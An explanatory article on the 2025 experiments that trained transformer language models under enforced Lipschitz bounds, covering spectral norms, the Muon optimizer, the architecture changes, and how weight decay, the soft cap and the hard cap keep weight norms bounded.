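# Training language models under an enforced Lipschitz bound: the 2025 experiments

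## What a Lipschitz bound says, and what the 2025 experiments tried to do

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes. A function f has the bound K if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where the double bars denote a norm, a chosen measure of a vector's length. A neural network with bound K can therefore magnify a change in its input by at most a factor of K. In 2025 a group centered at MIT trained language models of up to 145 million parameters and enforced such a bound throughout training by limiting the size of the weight matrices after every update.

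The smallest K that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is still a valid bound. The function 3x has the constant 3. The function x² has no Lipschitz bound on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 it has the bound 2. Bounds and constants are easy to mix up. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out that earlier literature listed the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, with a constant of 1, when the exact value is 1/4. The old figure was a valid bound but four times too large, and gaps like this can multiply from layer to layer.

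### How much a matrix stretches a vector

Most of a network's computation is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. Every other vector is a combination of those two directions, and W stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3. The vector (1, 0), for instance, goes to (2, 1), whose length is about 2.24. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of W. Every matrix has singular values, one for each of its principal directions, and the largest is called the spectral norm. When length is measured in the ordinary (Euclidean) way, the spectral norm of a matrix is also its Lipschitz constant, so W has Lipschitz constant 3.

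Euclidean length is awkward for comparing networks of different widths, because the length of a vector of ones grows with its number of entries. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) instead uses the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. A vector of ones then has norm 1 at any width. The RMS-to-RMS norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's RMS norm, and it equals the spectral norm times √(input width / output width).

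For the square matrix W, the two norms agree. Stacking W on top of a copy of itself gives a matrix that sends (1, 1) to (3, 3, 3, 3). The Euclidean length goes from 1.41 to 6, so the spectral norm rises from 3 to 4.24, even though the output only repeats the same values. The RMS norm still goes from 1 to 3.

A language model handles a sequence of vectors, one per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The max-token RMS norm of a sequence is the largest RMS norm among its token vectors, and the group states its bounds for transformers in this norm. If a model has a bound of 10 and every input token vector shifts by at most 0.01 in RMS norm, the output at each position shifts by at most 0.1 in RMS norm. A single entry can shift by more, because the RMS norm is a kind of average. For example, if one entry of a hundred-entry vector shifts by 1 and the rest stay the same, the shift has an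 RMS norm of 0.1.

### From the parts to the whole network

Two rules, both given short proofs by Luo and colleagues, let us calculate a bound for a whole network from the bounds of its parts. When one function feeds another, their bounds multiply, because an input shift of size δ becomes at most K₁δ after the first function and at most K₂K₁δ after the second. When a network adds the outputs of two functions of the same input, their bounds add.

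For example, a two-layer network might multiply its input by W, apply ReLU (which replaces negative entries with 0 and has Lipschitz constant 1), and then multiply by a second matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The second matrix also has singular values 3 and 1, so the multiplication rule gives a bound of 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. ReLU either passes or blocks each of the two entries, which gives four cases. In each case the network acts as a single matrix, and the spectral norms of these matrices are 3, 5, 5 and 0. The true constant is the largest of these, 5. The bound is larger than the true constant because W stretches most along (1, 1), the second matrix stretches most along (1, −1), and no input gets both stretches in full. If the network also adds its input to its output, the bound becomes 9 + 1 = 10.

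A Lipschitz bound for a whole network, proved from its weight norms, is a certificate. It holds for every input, including inputs the network will never receive. The proof has to assume the worst alignment between each layer and the next, which can make the bound loose.

### Transformers and how to score them

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Its embedding turns each token into a vector, which then passes through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention block compares a "query" vector at each position with "key" vectors at other positions, and the results determine how much each position's "value" vector contributes to a weighted average. An MLP block processes each position separately, multiplying by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplying by another matrix. A residual connection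 adds each block's output to its input. After the last block, a final matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Attention is a known obstacle to enforcing a Lipschitz bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no such bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

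Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. The baseline in the group's largest experiment has a loss of 3.28 and a perplexity of about 27, so its average uncertainty is like that of an even choice among 27 tokens. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises the perplexity by roughly a tenth. The group also reports accuracy, the share of positions at which the correct token has the highest score. All the figures come from validation text, which the group kept out of training. The small Shakespeare models predict single characters, so their losses can't be compared with those of the larger models, which predict tokens.

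### Muon and the matrix sign

Fixing a certificate in advance requires keeping the weight matrices from growing past a chosen size. How hard that is depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. This scaling does not depend on the matrix as a whole, so the spectral norm of an update can vary from step to step.

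Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix G factors as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the corresponding output and input directions. Muon takes a running average of gradients and sets all its singular values to nearly the same size while keeping the directions, without computing the factorization explicitly. Bernstein and Newhouse derive this update by finding the matrix with RMS-to-RMS norm 1 that lines up best with the gradient, which is UVᵀ times √(output width / input width). When this matrix is multiplied by the learning rate η, the update has a norm of about η at every step. The norm of a weight matrix can then grow by at most about η per step, so a correction of known strength is enough to limit it.

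The map from G to UVᵀ is called the matrix sign, or msign. It replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, much as the ordinary sign function replaces every positive number with 1. Computing U, Σ and V is slow on graphics processors and usually needs full 32-bit precision. A faster method uses only matrix multiplications and additions. The product GGᵀG equals UΣ³Vᵀ, so it cubes the singular values and leaves U and V unchanged. Any odd polynomial (one with only odd powers) can likewise be applied to all the singular values at once.

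A classical choice, which Luo and colleagues list as Björck orthogonalization, is to repeatedly replace G with 1.5G − 0.5GGᵀG. Dividing the matrix W above by 3 gives singular values of 1 and 0.333. The 1 stays the same, while the 0.333 becomes 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.999 over five rounds. The result is very close to msign(W), which for this W is the identity matrix. Muon uses other coefficients, which bring the singular values near 1 in fewer rounds but don't make them converge to exactly 1. With the coefficients the group chose for its largest models, a singular value can reach 1.145, and the group allows for that excess when it calculates how strongly to correct the weights.

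### Why anyone wants a bound, and what existed before

The oldest motive is robustness. Suppose an image classifier has a Lipschitz bound of K, measured in Euclidean length, and its top score leads the next by a margin m. A shift of size δ in the image moves each score by at most Kδ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Kδ, and the answer can't change if δ is smaller than m/(2K). With K = 10 and m = 1, no shift smaller than 0.05 can change the answer, even one designed by an attacker. The guarantee weakens as K grows, and at K = 10,000 it covers only shifts smaller than 0.00005.

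A Lipschitz bound has other uses too. It can keep activations (the vectors inside the network) from growing too large, which should make training less likely to diverge suddenly. It also limits how much later layers can magnify the rounding errors from quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. In differentially private training, engineers add noise to hide the influence of any single person's data. The noise has to match the largest influence one example could have, and limits on the layers can cap that influence beforehand. Kim and colleagues also mention training GANs, pairs of networks in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, and designing networks that can run backwards.

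By 2025 researchers had enforced such constraints in several kinds of network. They had divided the weights of GANs by their spectral norms, built recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) from matrices that preserve the length of vectors, and trained MLPs and convolutional image classifiers with certificates. Work on transformers lagged behind, and the closest attempt was *LipsFormer* (2023), in which Xianbiao Qi and colleagues replaced the parts of a vision transformer with Lipschitz continuous ones and normalized the weight matrices at the start of training. They did not constrain the size of the matrices after that, so nobody could know the final bound until training ended.

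### The work of 2025

The group wanted to choose the bound before training, enforce it at every step, and still match the performance of an ordinary model. They tested methods on small MLPs that classify images, then on transformers with 2 million parameters trained on Shakespeare, and finally on transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Repeating the experiments takes little compute. The largest runs take five to ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and the others take under five minutes on one.

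The work came out in stages, starting with Laker Newhouse's MIT master's thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, dated May 2025. The thesis sets out the theory behind Muon and includes a chapter on limiting weight norms during training. In June, Franz Louis Cesista published a technical post on using msign to clip singular values to a chosen range. The joint paper followed in July, by Newhouse, Preston Hess, Cesista, Andrii Zahorodnii, Jeremy Bernstein and Phillip Isola (Newhouse's thesis adviser).

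Newhouse, Hess, Cesista and colleagues (2025) summarize their main result at the largest scale in *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, the page that hosts their data and some of the trained models. A transformer with a bound of 10 predicts 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline raises the bound to 10^264. A bound that large has no practical use as a guarantee, because it would allow the output to move by 1 after an input shift of 10^−264, which is far too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

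Newhouse's thesis and the paper report different bounds for the same accuracies. The thesis abstract gives 600 where the paper gives 10, and 10^274 where the paper gives 10^264. For the Shakespeare model, at 60% accuracy, it gives 4 where the paper gives 2. Since the accuracies are the same, a tighter calculation seems a likelier cause than better models, though different training settings could also explain some of the difference. The paper's July figures are the ones to quote.

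The paper does not seem to have passed peer review. A June 2026 copy of the data page still cites it as a preprint, and no conference or journal version has turned up. Work on the ideas has continued, and in October 2025 *Rethinking Maximal Update Parametrization* (Cesista, 2025) proposed optimizers that control weight norms while choosing the update, whereas the July method corrects the weights afterwards. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, 2026) proved a universal approximation theorem: a certain class of Lipschitz transformers can approximate any function in a suitable space of Lipschitz-constrained functions as closely as desired, regardless of the number of tokens. The theorem leaves open whether training can find the weights that do this.

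## Replacing the transformer parts that have no Lipschitz bound

The rules for combining bounds only help if every part of a network has a finite bound, and several parts of a standard transformer don't. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) based their large model on one from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. They replaced or removed the parts that prevented them from certifying a Lipschitz bound.

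Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, had designed the new attention and residual connections so that a learning rate tuned on a small model would stay close to optimal on a wider or deeper one. To achieve this, they gave every part of a network a "sensitivity", an estimate of its Lipschitz bound, and arranged the parts so that each block has a sensitivity of 1. Their initial weights met the conditions this requires, but they did not enforce those conditions during training.

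### Why standard attention has no global bound

Standard attention scores a query against a key by taking their dot product, and softmax turns the scores into the weights for averaging the values. Queries and keys are both linear in the input, so doubling every input vector multiplies the scores by four.

Kim and colleagues showed with single-number tokens that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound. For example, take the tokens 0, s and −s, each serving as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output at the first position is 0. If the first token moves to a small positive number t, its scores become t², ts and −ts, and weight moves from −s to s. Near t = 0, the output changes 2s²/3 + 1/3 times as fast as t. The term 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens, and it grows without limit as s increases.

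With s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.76, 58 times as far. With s = 100, a move of 0.01 takes the output to 57.5, about 5,750 times as far. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't fix this. Kim and colleagues also searched for the inputs at which a trained attention layer was most sensitive, and the sensitivity kept rising for as long as they searched.

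Changing how attention computes its scores can give it a Lipschitz bound. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and proved a global bound for this version when queries and keys share one weight matrix. In eight-layer models trained on character-level text with a fixed learning rate, the new attention had a test loss of 1.024, against 1.017 for the dot product. Dividing each attention block's output by its proven bound raised the loss to 1.079.

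Another option is to keep the dot product and limit the inputs. Dot-product attention has a Lipschitz bound when its inputs are limited, although Luo and colleagues note that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction as minor because a model has finitely many possible inputs. Kim and colleagues were more cautious. A finite bound can still be too large to use, and the range of inputs to each layer depends on the weights of all the layers before it. Newhouse and colleagues limited the inputs anyway, and their weight caps make the range at each layer predictable.

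### Dividing by d and multiplying by 1/3

Standard attention divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. The usual reason is that two random vectors, with entries of mean 0 and variance 1, have a dot product of typical size √d. But training can align queries and keys much more closely than random vectors, and two perfectly aligned vectors of RMS norm 1 have a dot product of d. In the group's large model, d is 128, so the maximum score is 11.3 after division by √128 and 1 after division by 128.

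Large and colleagues proved that attention with division by d has a bound of 1, provided that every query, key and value has an RMS norm of at most 1. They measured each set of vectors in the max-token RMS norm and counted the input shift as the query shift plus the key shift plus the value shift. Their proof treats two effects separately:

- If the values shift, the output shifts by a weighted average of those shifts, which is no larger than the largest of them.
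- If the queries or keys shift, the attention weights change. A dot product divided by d is at most the product of the two RMS norms. The changes in the weights at any position therefore add up to at most the query shift times the largest key norm, plus the key shift times the largest query norm. The effect on the output is at most this total times the largest value norm.

Since all these norms are at most 1, the output moves by no more than the sum of the three shifts. If the scores were divided by √d instead of d, the second effect could be √d times larger, so the bound would grow with the width of the queries. Sequence length doesn't affect the bound in this norm, because the attention weights at each position always sum to 1.

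The factor of 1/3 is needed because queries, keys and values all come from the same input. If the input shifts by δ and the three weight matrices have norm 1, each of the three can shift by up to δ, so the output can shift by up to 3δ. Multiplying the output by 1/3 brings the bound back to 1. In the example above with s = 1, if all three tokens can move, the first output changes at most 5/3 times as fast as they do before this scaling, which is within the limit of 3.

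Transformers split each query, key and value among several parallel heads, and Large and colleagues extended their result by applying it to each head. This requires a norm of at most 1 within every head. A cap on the whole query matrix doesn't quite ensure that, because a query with an overall RMS norm of 1 can have most of its length in one head.

The new scaling makes attention less selective. With scores between −1 and 1, one token can have at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a single token can get at most 0.7% of the total weight, compared with 0.1% under an even split. Sharper attention requires larger queries and keys or a larger scale factor on the scores, either of which raises the bound. Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the scale factor, so they tried many values.

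### Averaging at the residual connections

An ordinary residual connection computes x + block(x). If the block has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the sum has a bound of 2. The sum reaches this bound when the block returns its input unchanged, because the output is then 2x. After 24 such connections, the bound is 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

Large and colleagues used a weighted average, (1 − 1/L)x + (1/L)block(x), where L is the number of residual connections. If each block has a bound of 1, each average has a bound of (1 − 1/L) + 1/L = 1, so the network's bound stays at 1 however many blocks it has. They also proved that the averaging keeps the network's second derivatives under a limit that doesn't depend on depth, which helps when reusing a learning rate on a deeper model.

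In the group's large model, L is 24, for 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks. L is described as the number of layers in the paper's main text, but in the appendix it is the number of residual connections. The speedrun model had no attention block in its seventh layer, and the group put one back.

The average also keeps activations small. If x and block(x) both have norms of at most 1, so does their average. With embeddings and weight matrices of norm 1 or less, no activation can exceed norm 1. Attention's bound of 1 depends on this limit, so it continues to hold, and the whole chain keeps its bound of 1.

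This no longer holds when the weight caps rise above 1. If every block had a bound of 3, for example, each connection would multiply the network's bound by 1 + 2/24, and 24 connections would multiply it by 6.8. The actual growth is worse, because larger weights also let activations grow from layer to layer, and the bound on attention grows with the size of its inputs. Later blocks can then multiply the bound by more than earlier ones, and adding layers raises it. Newhouse and colleagues could not get high accuracy with every norm held to 1, so most of their large models have bounds that depend on depth.

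Averaging also limits each block's contribution, giving its output a weight of at most 1/24, whereas an ordinary residual connection adds the output in full. After all 24 connections, the original embedding still has a direct weight of (23/24)^24, or about 0.36.

### Removing layer norm and QK norm

Layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (s, −s) has mean 0, so the output is (1, −1) for any positive s and (−1, 1) for any negative s. Changing s from 0.001 to −0.001 moves each input entry by 0.002 and each output entry by 2, so layer norm magnifies the change 1,000 times. Changing s from 0.000001 to −0.000001 raises the factor to a million. The factor grows without limit as the variance goes to zero, so layer norm has no Lipschitz bound.

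Most implementations add a small positive number ε to the variance before taking the square root. For very small s, the first output entry is then about s/√ε, so the magnification is at most 1/√ε. Kim and colleagues proved a bound for layer norm that grows at this rate as ε shrinks. The bound is finite, but with ε = 10^−6, layer norm can still magnify a shift 1,000 times. A network with such a layer norm in front of each of its 24 blocks, weighted residual connections, and a bound of 1 everywhere else would have a certificate of about 10^39.

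Large and colleagues kept layer norm and assigned it a sensitivity of 1, which is roughly right for inputs with RMS norm near 1 but isn't a guaranteed bound. Newhouse and colleagues removed both layer norm and QK norm, which rescales queries and keys in a similar way and has the same problem.

Layer norm resets each vector to about norm 1 before it enters a block, as the proof for attention requires. With layer norm removed, the activations stay small only if the embeddings and weight matrices do.

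### Rescaling the GeLU

The MLP blocks in the speedrun use squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU. Its slope at a positive x is 2x, which grows without limit, so it has no Lipschitz bound. Raising an input from 10 to 10.1 raises the output from 100 to 102.01, a change about 20 times as large.

Newhouse and colleagues replaced the activation function with GeLU divided by 1.1289. GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Its slope is steepest at x = √2, where it is 1.1289, so the rescaled version has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The rescaling shrinks large positive entries by about 11%.

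Large and colleagues had instead multiplied GeLU by √2 and treated the result as having a sensitivity of 1. They chose the factor for typical inputs, with a balanced mix of positive and negative entries, because GeLU maps the negative ones close to zero. The slope of this version can reach about 1.6, so the estimate is good enough for choosing a learning rate but not for a certificate, which has to cover the worst case.

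### Embeddings, starting weights and other removals

The activations can stay within norm 1 only if the embeddings start within it. The main text of the paper describes capping the RMS norm of each embedding vector at 1 after every step, while the appendix describes rescaling every vector to an RMS norm of exactly 1, which also lengthens the short ones. The released code should show which method was used. Both keep the embeddings within norm 1, as the certificate requires.

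The group initialized the other weight matrices as semi-orthogonal, so all their singular values equal 1. Large and colleagues used orthogonal starting weights to meet the conditions of their proofs. They note that for nearly square matrices this also makes the bound on each layer almost exact, because the matrix stretches nearly every input by the same factor.

The group also removed the speedrun model's long skip connections, which carry the outputs of early layers directly to much later ones, and its learnable scales, which multiply signals by numbers adjusted during training. A skip connection adds another term to the bound. A learnable scale has a Lipschitz constant equal to its absolute value, which limits on the weight matrices don't constrain.

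The researchers also removed the logit softcap to find out whether training could work without any of the usual stabilizers. The softcap poses no problem for the bound, because it replaces a score x with c·tanh(x/c) for some fixed c, and the slope of this function is never above 1. Without weight caps, the modified model diverged.

Newhouse and colleagues report no runs that add these changes one at a time, so the effect of each on the loss is unknown. Their results include a model with no weight constraint, labeled "Baseline (Modula)" after the software library that Large and colleagues released. It reached a loss of 3.491, while the original speedrun model reached 3.280 on the same number of tokens. Newhouse and colleagues don't explain the label, but if it refers to the architecture of Large and colleagues, switching to that architecture raised the perplexity by about 23% even without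 a weight constraint.

The changes to the large model's architecture and starting weights are:

| Old part | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores divided by √d | No global bound, and a bound that grows with d even for inputs of norm 1 | Division by d, with the output multiplied by 1/3 |
| Residual connection x + block(x) | Can double the bound each time | (1 − 1/L)x + (1/L)block(x), with L = 24 |
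| Layer norm or RMS normalization before blocks | Magnification without limit as the variance or norm goes to zero, if ε = 0 | None |
| QK norm | Same as layer norm | None |
| Squared ReLU | Slope of 2x, which has no limit | GeLU/1.1289 |
| Unconstrained embeddings | Activations can start above norm 1 | RMS norm held to at most 1 |
| Speedrun's starting weights | Singular values not set to a common size | Semi-orthogonal matrices |
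| Long skip connections | Add terms to the bound | None |
| Learnable scales | Can grow during training | None |
| Logit softcap | None for the bound; removed to test training without stabilizers | None |
| Missing attention block in the seventh layer | None for the bound | Block restored |

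## Holding the weight norms down at every training step

Newhouse and colleagues corrected every weight matrix after every update to hold the Lipschitz bound and keep activations small without layer norm. The correction has to be strong enough to undo whatever the update added to the matrix's norm, so choosing a method starts with working out how much one update can add.

### Why a known update norm makes a strict cap possible

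Adding an update to a weight matrix can raise each singular value by at most the spectral norm of the update. A singular value rises by that much only when the update stretches the same directions as the weights do. Muon's update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η, provided the approximate matrix sign never returns a singular value above 1.

Suppose the cap on singular values is 1 and η is 0.01. If no singular value exceeds 1 before the update, none exceeds 1.01 after it. Any correction that maps singular values between 0 and 1.01 to values no greater than 1 restores the cap. The same argument then applies to the next step, so training never requires measuring the singular values.

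For a rectangular matrix, the cap applies to the RMS-to-RMS norm, so the singular values below are rescaled to match that norm unless otherwise noted.

AdamW has no comparable limit, because the spectral norm of its updates depends on the pattern of signs in their entries. For a 256 × 256 update whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01, the spectral norm is 2.56 if all the signs agree and 0.16 if the rows are perpendicular to one another. A correction strong enough for the first update would be 16 times stronger than necessary for the second.

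Under AdamW, a method can still hold a cap if it measures the largest singular value and divides by it, but not if it relies on a known update size to set its strength. Newhouse and colleagues did not test their soft and hard caps with AdamW.

### How weight decay becomes a cap

Weight decay multiplies a weight matrix by 1 − λη at every step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. If the norm of the matrix is w, the decay reduces it to w(1 − λη), and a Muon update can then add at most η. The norm can't rise any further once the two effects balance:

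w = w(1 − λη) + η

Subtracting w from both sides leaves λη·w = η, so w = 1/λ. The learning rate η cancels, so the limit stays the same when the learning rate changes during training.

With λ = 1 and η = 0.01, a norm of 0.9 can rise to at most 0.901, a norm of 1 stays at 1 or falls, and a norm of 3 falls to at most 2.98. A matrix that starts within the cap stays within it, and one that starts outside moves towards it by about 1% of the remaining distance per step.

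Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, who reached it from another direction. They studied a family of optimizers whose steps always have the same size in some chosen norm. Muon belongs to the family, with the spectral norm. If O is Muon's normalized direction, with norm 1, then a step with weight decay is

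W − ηO − ληW = (1 − λη)W + λη(−O/λ)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old weights and a matrix of norm 1/λ. If the old weights have a norm of at most 1/λ, so does the average. Without weight decay, Pethick and colleagues could bound the norm's growth only by the sum of the step sizes, which is 10 after 1,000 steps of 0.01.

Their argument also works in other norms, but weight decay then limits a different quantity. With an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, weight decay keeps the absolute value of every matrix entry at or below 1/λ. A 256 × 256 matrix that meets this limit can still have a spectral norm of 256/λ.

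The weighted average also means that weight decay changes the problem the optimizer solves. *LionMuon* (2026) states formally that Muon with weight decay minimizes the loss only over matrices of norm at most 1/λ. For a simple quadratic loss, Apte (2026) proved in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that the norm ends up no larger than 1/λ, whatever the starting weights and momentum, as long as λη never exceeds 1 and the step sizes add up to infinity. Muon therefore cannot converge to the best matrix if that matrix has a larger norm.

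In ordinary practice, the limit is loose. Apte reports that λ = 0.1 has become standard in published recipes for large models, and that a common version of Muon multiplies the update, but not the decay, by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs and 1,024 inputs, the same balance then gives a spectral norm of 0.2 × 64/0.1 = 128, or an RMS-to-RMS norm of 64, so a cap of 1 would require far stronger decay.

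Weights usually stay well below the limit because real updates don't line up perfectly with them. Apte found that weights also shrink as the learning rate falls. In a model with 932 million parameters, the typical size of a weight dropped by about 60% from its peak. Multiplying the weight decay by η/η_max, where η is the current learning rate and η_max is its peak, kept the weights at a roughly constant size, and the model reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps.

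Scaling the decay this way removes the cap on the weight norm that a certificate needs. Substituting the scaled decay into the balance equation gives w = η_max/(λη), which equals 1/λ at the peak learning rate but is ten times larger once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak.

### Seven corrections

Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with six other corrections. In their exact forms, all seven change a matrix's singular values but not its principal directions. The table shows the effect of each on a matrix whose singular values are 1.01, 1.005 and 0.5 after a Muon update with η = 0.01. The cap is 1.

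| Method | What happens to a singular value σ | 1.01, 1.005 and 0.5 become | Guarantees the cap with Muon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (λ = 1) | Becomes (1 − λη)σ | 1.000, 0.995, 0.495 | Yes |
| Spectral weight decay (strength 0.05) | Largest shrinks by 5%, others stay | 0.960, 1.005, 0.5 | No |
| Spectral normalization | All divided by the same factor, which brings the largest to the cap | 1, 0.995, 0.495 | Yes, if the measurement of the largest is exact |
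| Projection to equal singular values | Becomes the cap | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, once the polynomial has converged |
| Spectral hammer | Largest becomes the cap, others stay | 1, 1.005, 0.5 | No |
| Spectral soft cap (α = 0.058) | Falls by an amount that grows steeply with σ | 1.000, 0.995, 0.4997 | Yes |
| Spectral hard cap | Becomes the smaller of σ and the cap | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes, apart from errors in the matrix sign |

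Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, including those far below the cap. At 1% per step, a singular value that the updates never reinforce halves in 69 steps. Spectral normalization rescales the whole matrix so that its largest singular value equals the cap. This has much the same effect as weight decay when each update raises the largest singular value by as much as it can. If the largest singular value is still at the cap, the rescaling changes nothing, and if it has fallen below the cap, the rescaling increases every singular value.

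At the other extreme, spectral weight decay and the spectral hammer change only the largest singular value. The researchers designed the hammer for AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate in a few directions, whereas Muon's updates act in all directions at once. Suppose a 256 × 256 matrix starts with every singular value at 1, and each rises by 0.01 per step. The hammer resets only one per step, so it takes more than 250 steps to reach the last one, and by then the norm has passed 3.5. Spectral weight decay removes only a fraction of the largest value at each step and doesn't reset it to a preset cap.

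Projecting a weight matrix to equal singular values holds its norm exactly. The method repeatedly applies an odd polynomial to the weights, as Muon does to the update to compute its matrix sign. The projection discards information, because a matrix normally learns to amplify some directions and suppress others, and afterwards it stretches all of them equally. The exception is a singular value of exactly 0, which stays at 0 because an odd polynomial maps 0 to 0.

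Newhouse and colleagues tracked the norm of a hidden matrix in small image classifiers trained with Muon. Spectral normalization and the projection kept the norm at the limit, while weight decay, the soft cap and the hard cap kept it below. With the hammer, the norm exceeded the limit but was falling back towards it by the end of the 50 passes through the data, as the learning rate fell to zero. The team used spectral normalization and the two caps in the transformer experiments because these methods also gave the best results on the small classifiers.

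### Deriving the soft cap

The ideal correction replaces each singular value σ with the smaller of σ and the cap. Doing this exactly requires the slow factorization into U, Σ and V, so the soft cap approximates it with two odd polynomials:

p₁(x) = x − αx³

p₂(x) = x + αx³

The training code chooses a small strength α at each step. In matrix form, the first polynomial computes X = W − αWWᵀW, and the second computes X + αXXᵀX.

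The first polynomial lowers large singular values more than small ones, but it still takes more than necessary from the small ones. The second gives most of that back. Applying p₁ and then p₂ gives

p₂(p₁(x)) = x − αx³ + α(x − αx³)³ = x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹

The terms in x³ cancel, so for small α the loss is about 3α²x⁵. Halving a singular value therefore cuts its loss by a factor of about 32, compared with a factor of 8 for a single cubic.

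What remains is to find the α that just holds the cap. Take a singular value at the cap, σ_max, and follow it through one training step in the worst case. Weight decay, if there is any, reduces it to σ_max(1 − λη), and the update then adds η. The result is

k = σ_max(1 − λη) + η

The polynomials have to bring k back to σ_max or lower. The smallest α that does so makes σ_max a fixed point of the whole step, so that p₂(p₁(k)) = σ_max. Written out, this is a quartic equation in α:

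−k⁹α⁴ + 3k⁷α³ − 3k⁵α² + k − σ_max = 0

A solution exists if k is at or above the cap. With α = 0, the polynomials leave k unchanged, and with α = 1/k², the first polynomial sends k to 0. Some α between these values takes k exactly to σ_max, and any standard numerical solver can find it. This is the paper's Theorem 3.1: if the norm starts within the cap, there is a smallest α that keeps it there after a Muon update followed by the soft cap.

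The paper's proof checks only the largest singular value, k. That is enough when the combined polynomial increases from 0 to k, because every smaller singular value then also ends up below the cap. The polynomial increases over this range if αk² is at most 1/3. Without weight decay, η can therefore be up to about 30% of the cap, so only very large steps could leave a smaller singular value above the cap.

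For a worked example, let the cap be 1 and η be 0.01, with no weight decay. Then k = 1.01, k⁵ = 1.051, k⁷ = 1.072 and k⁹ = 1.094. The equation becomes

3.153α² − 3.216α³ + 1.094α⁴ = 0.01

The first term alone would give α = 0.056. Solving the full equation gives α = 0.058. Substituting 0.058 back into the equation gives 0.01061 − 0.00063 + 0.00001 = 0.00999, which agrees with 0.01 to within rounding.

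Weight decay with the same cap has λ = 1 and takes 1% from everything. The two methods differ most for small singular values:

| Singular value | Loss under the soft cap | Loss under weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| 0.9 | 0.0057 | 0.0090 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.0010 |

A single cubic strong enough to lower a singular value of 1.01 to 1 would also lower one of 0.5 by 0.0012, about four times as much as the soft cap does.

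Weight decay is a special case of the soft cap. If λ = 1/σ_max, then k already equals σ_max before the polynomials are applied, so α = 0. With weaker decay, the polynomials must also reduce the norm.

The solver has to run again whenever the learning rate η changes. For small steps, α is roughly proportional to the square root of η, so when η falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, α should fall from 0.058 to 0.0058. If α stayed at 0.058, any singular value above about 0.4 would shrink more at each step than an update could restore. This would lower the effective cap from 1 to about 0.4 and shrink the weights unnecessarily near the end of training.

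Even with the right α, the soft cap is a little stronger than it needs to be, because α is calculated as if every update lined up perfectly with the weights. Newhouse and colleagues note that updates may line up less well late in training, which can make the norm shrink slightly.

### Building the hard cap from the matrix sign

The hard cap aims at the ideal correction itself, and it uses the matrix sign to avoid the slow factorization. It starts from an identity for ordinary numbers. For a cap of β, the smaller of x and β is

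½[β + x − |β − x|] = ½[β + x − (β − x)·sign(β − x)]

If x is 0.5 and β is 1, this gives ½(1.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. If x is 1.2, it gives ½(2.2 − 0.2) = 1.

The same formula has to act on the singular values of a matrix W = UΣVᵀ without changing U and V. Replacing x with W and β with β times the identity matrix doesn't work, because the identity generally doesn't share the principal directions of W. The matrix sign of W does share them. Writing O for msign(W) = UVᵀ, the difference

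βO − W = U(βI − Σ)Vᵀ

has the numbers β − σ in the right places. Some of these are negative, for singular values above the cap, and a second matrix sign picks out their signs:

msign(βO − W) = U·sign(βI − Σ)·Vᵀ

Multiplying βO − W by the transpose of this matrix and then by O puts |β − σ| in place of each singular value, since UᵀU and VᵀV cancel in the middle. The hard cap is therefore

½[βO + W − (βO − W)·msign(βO − W)ᵀ·O]

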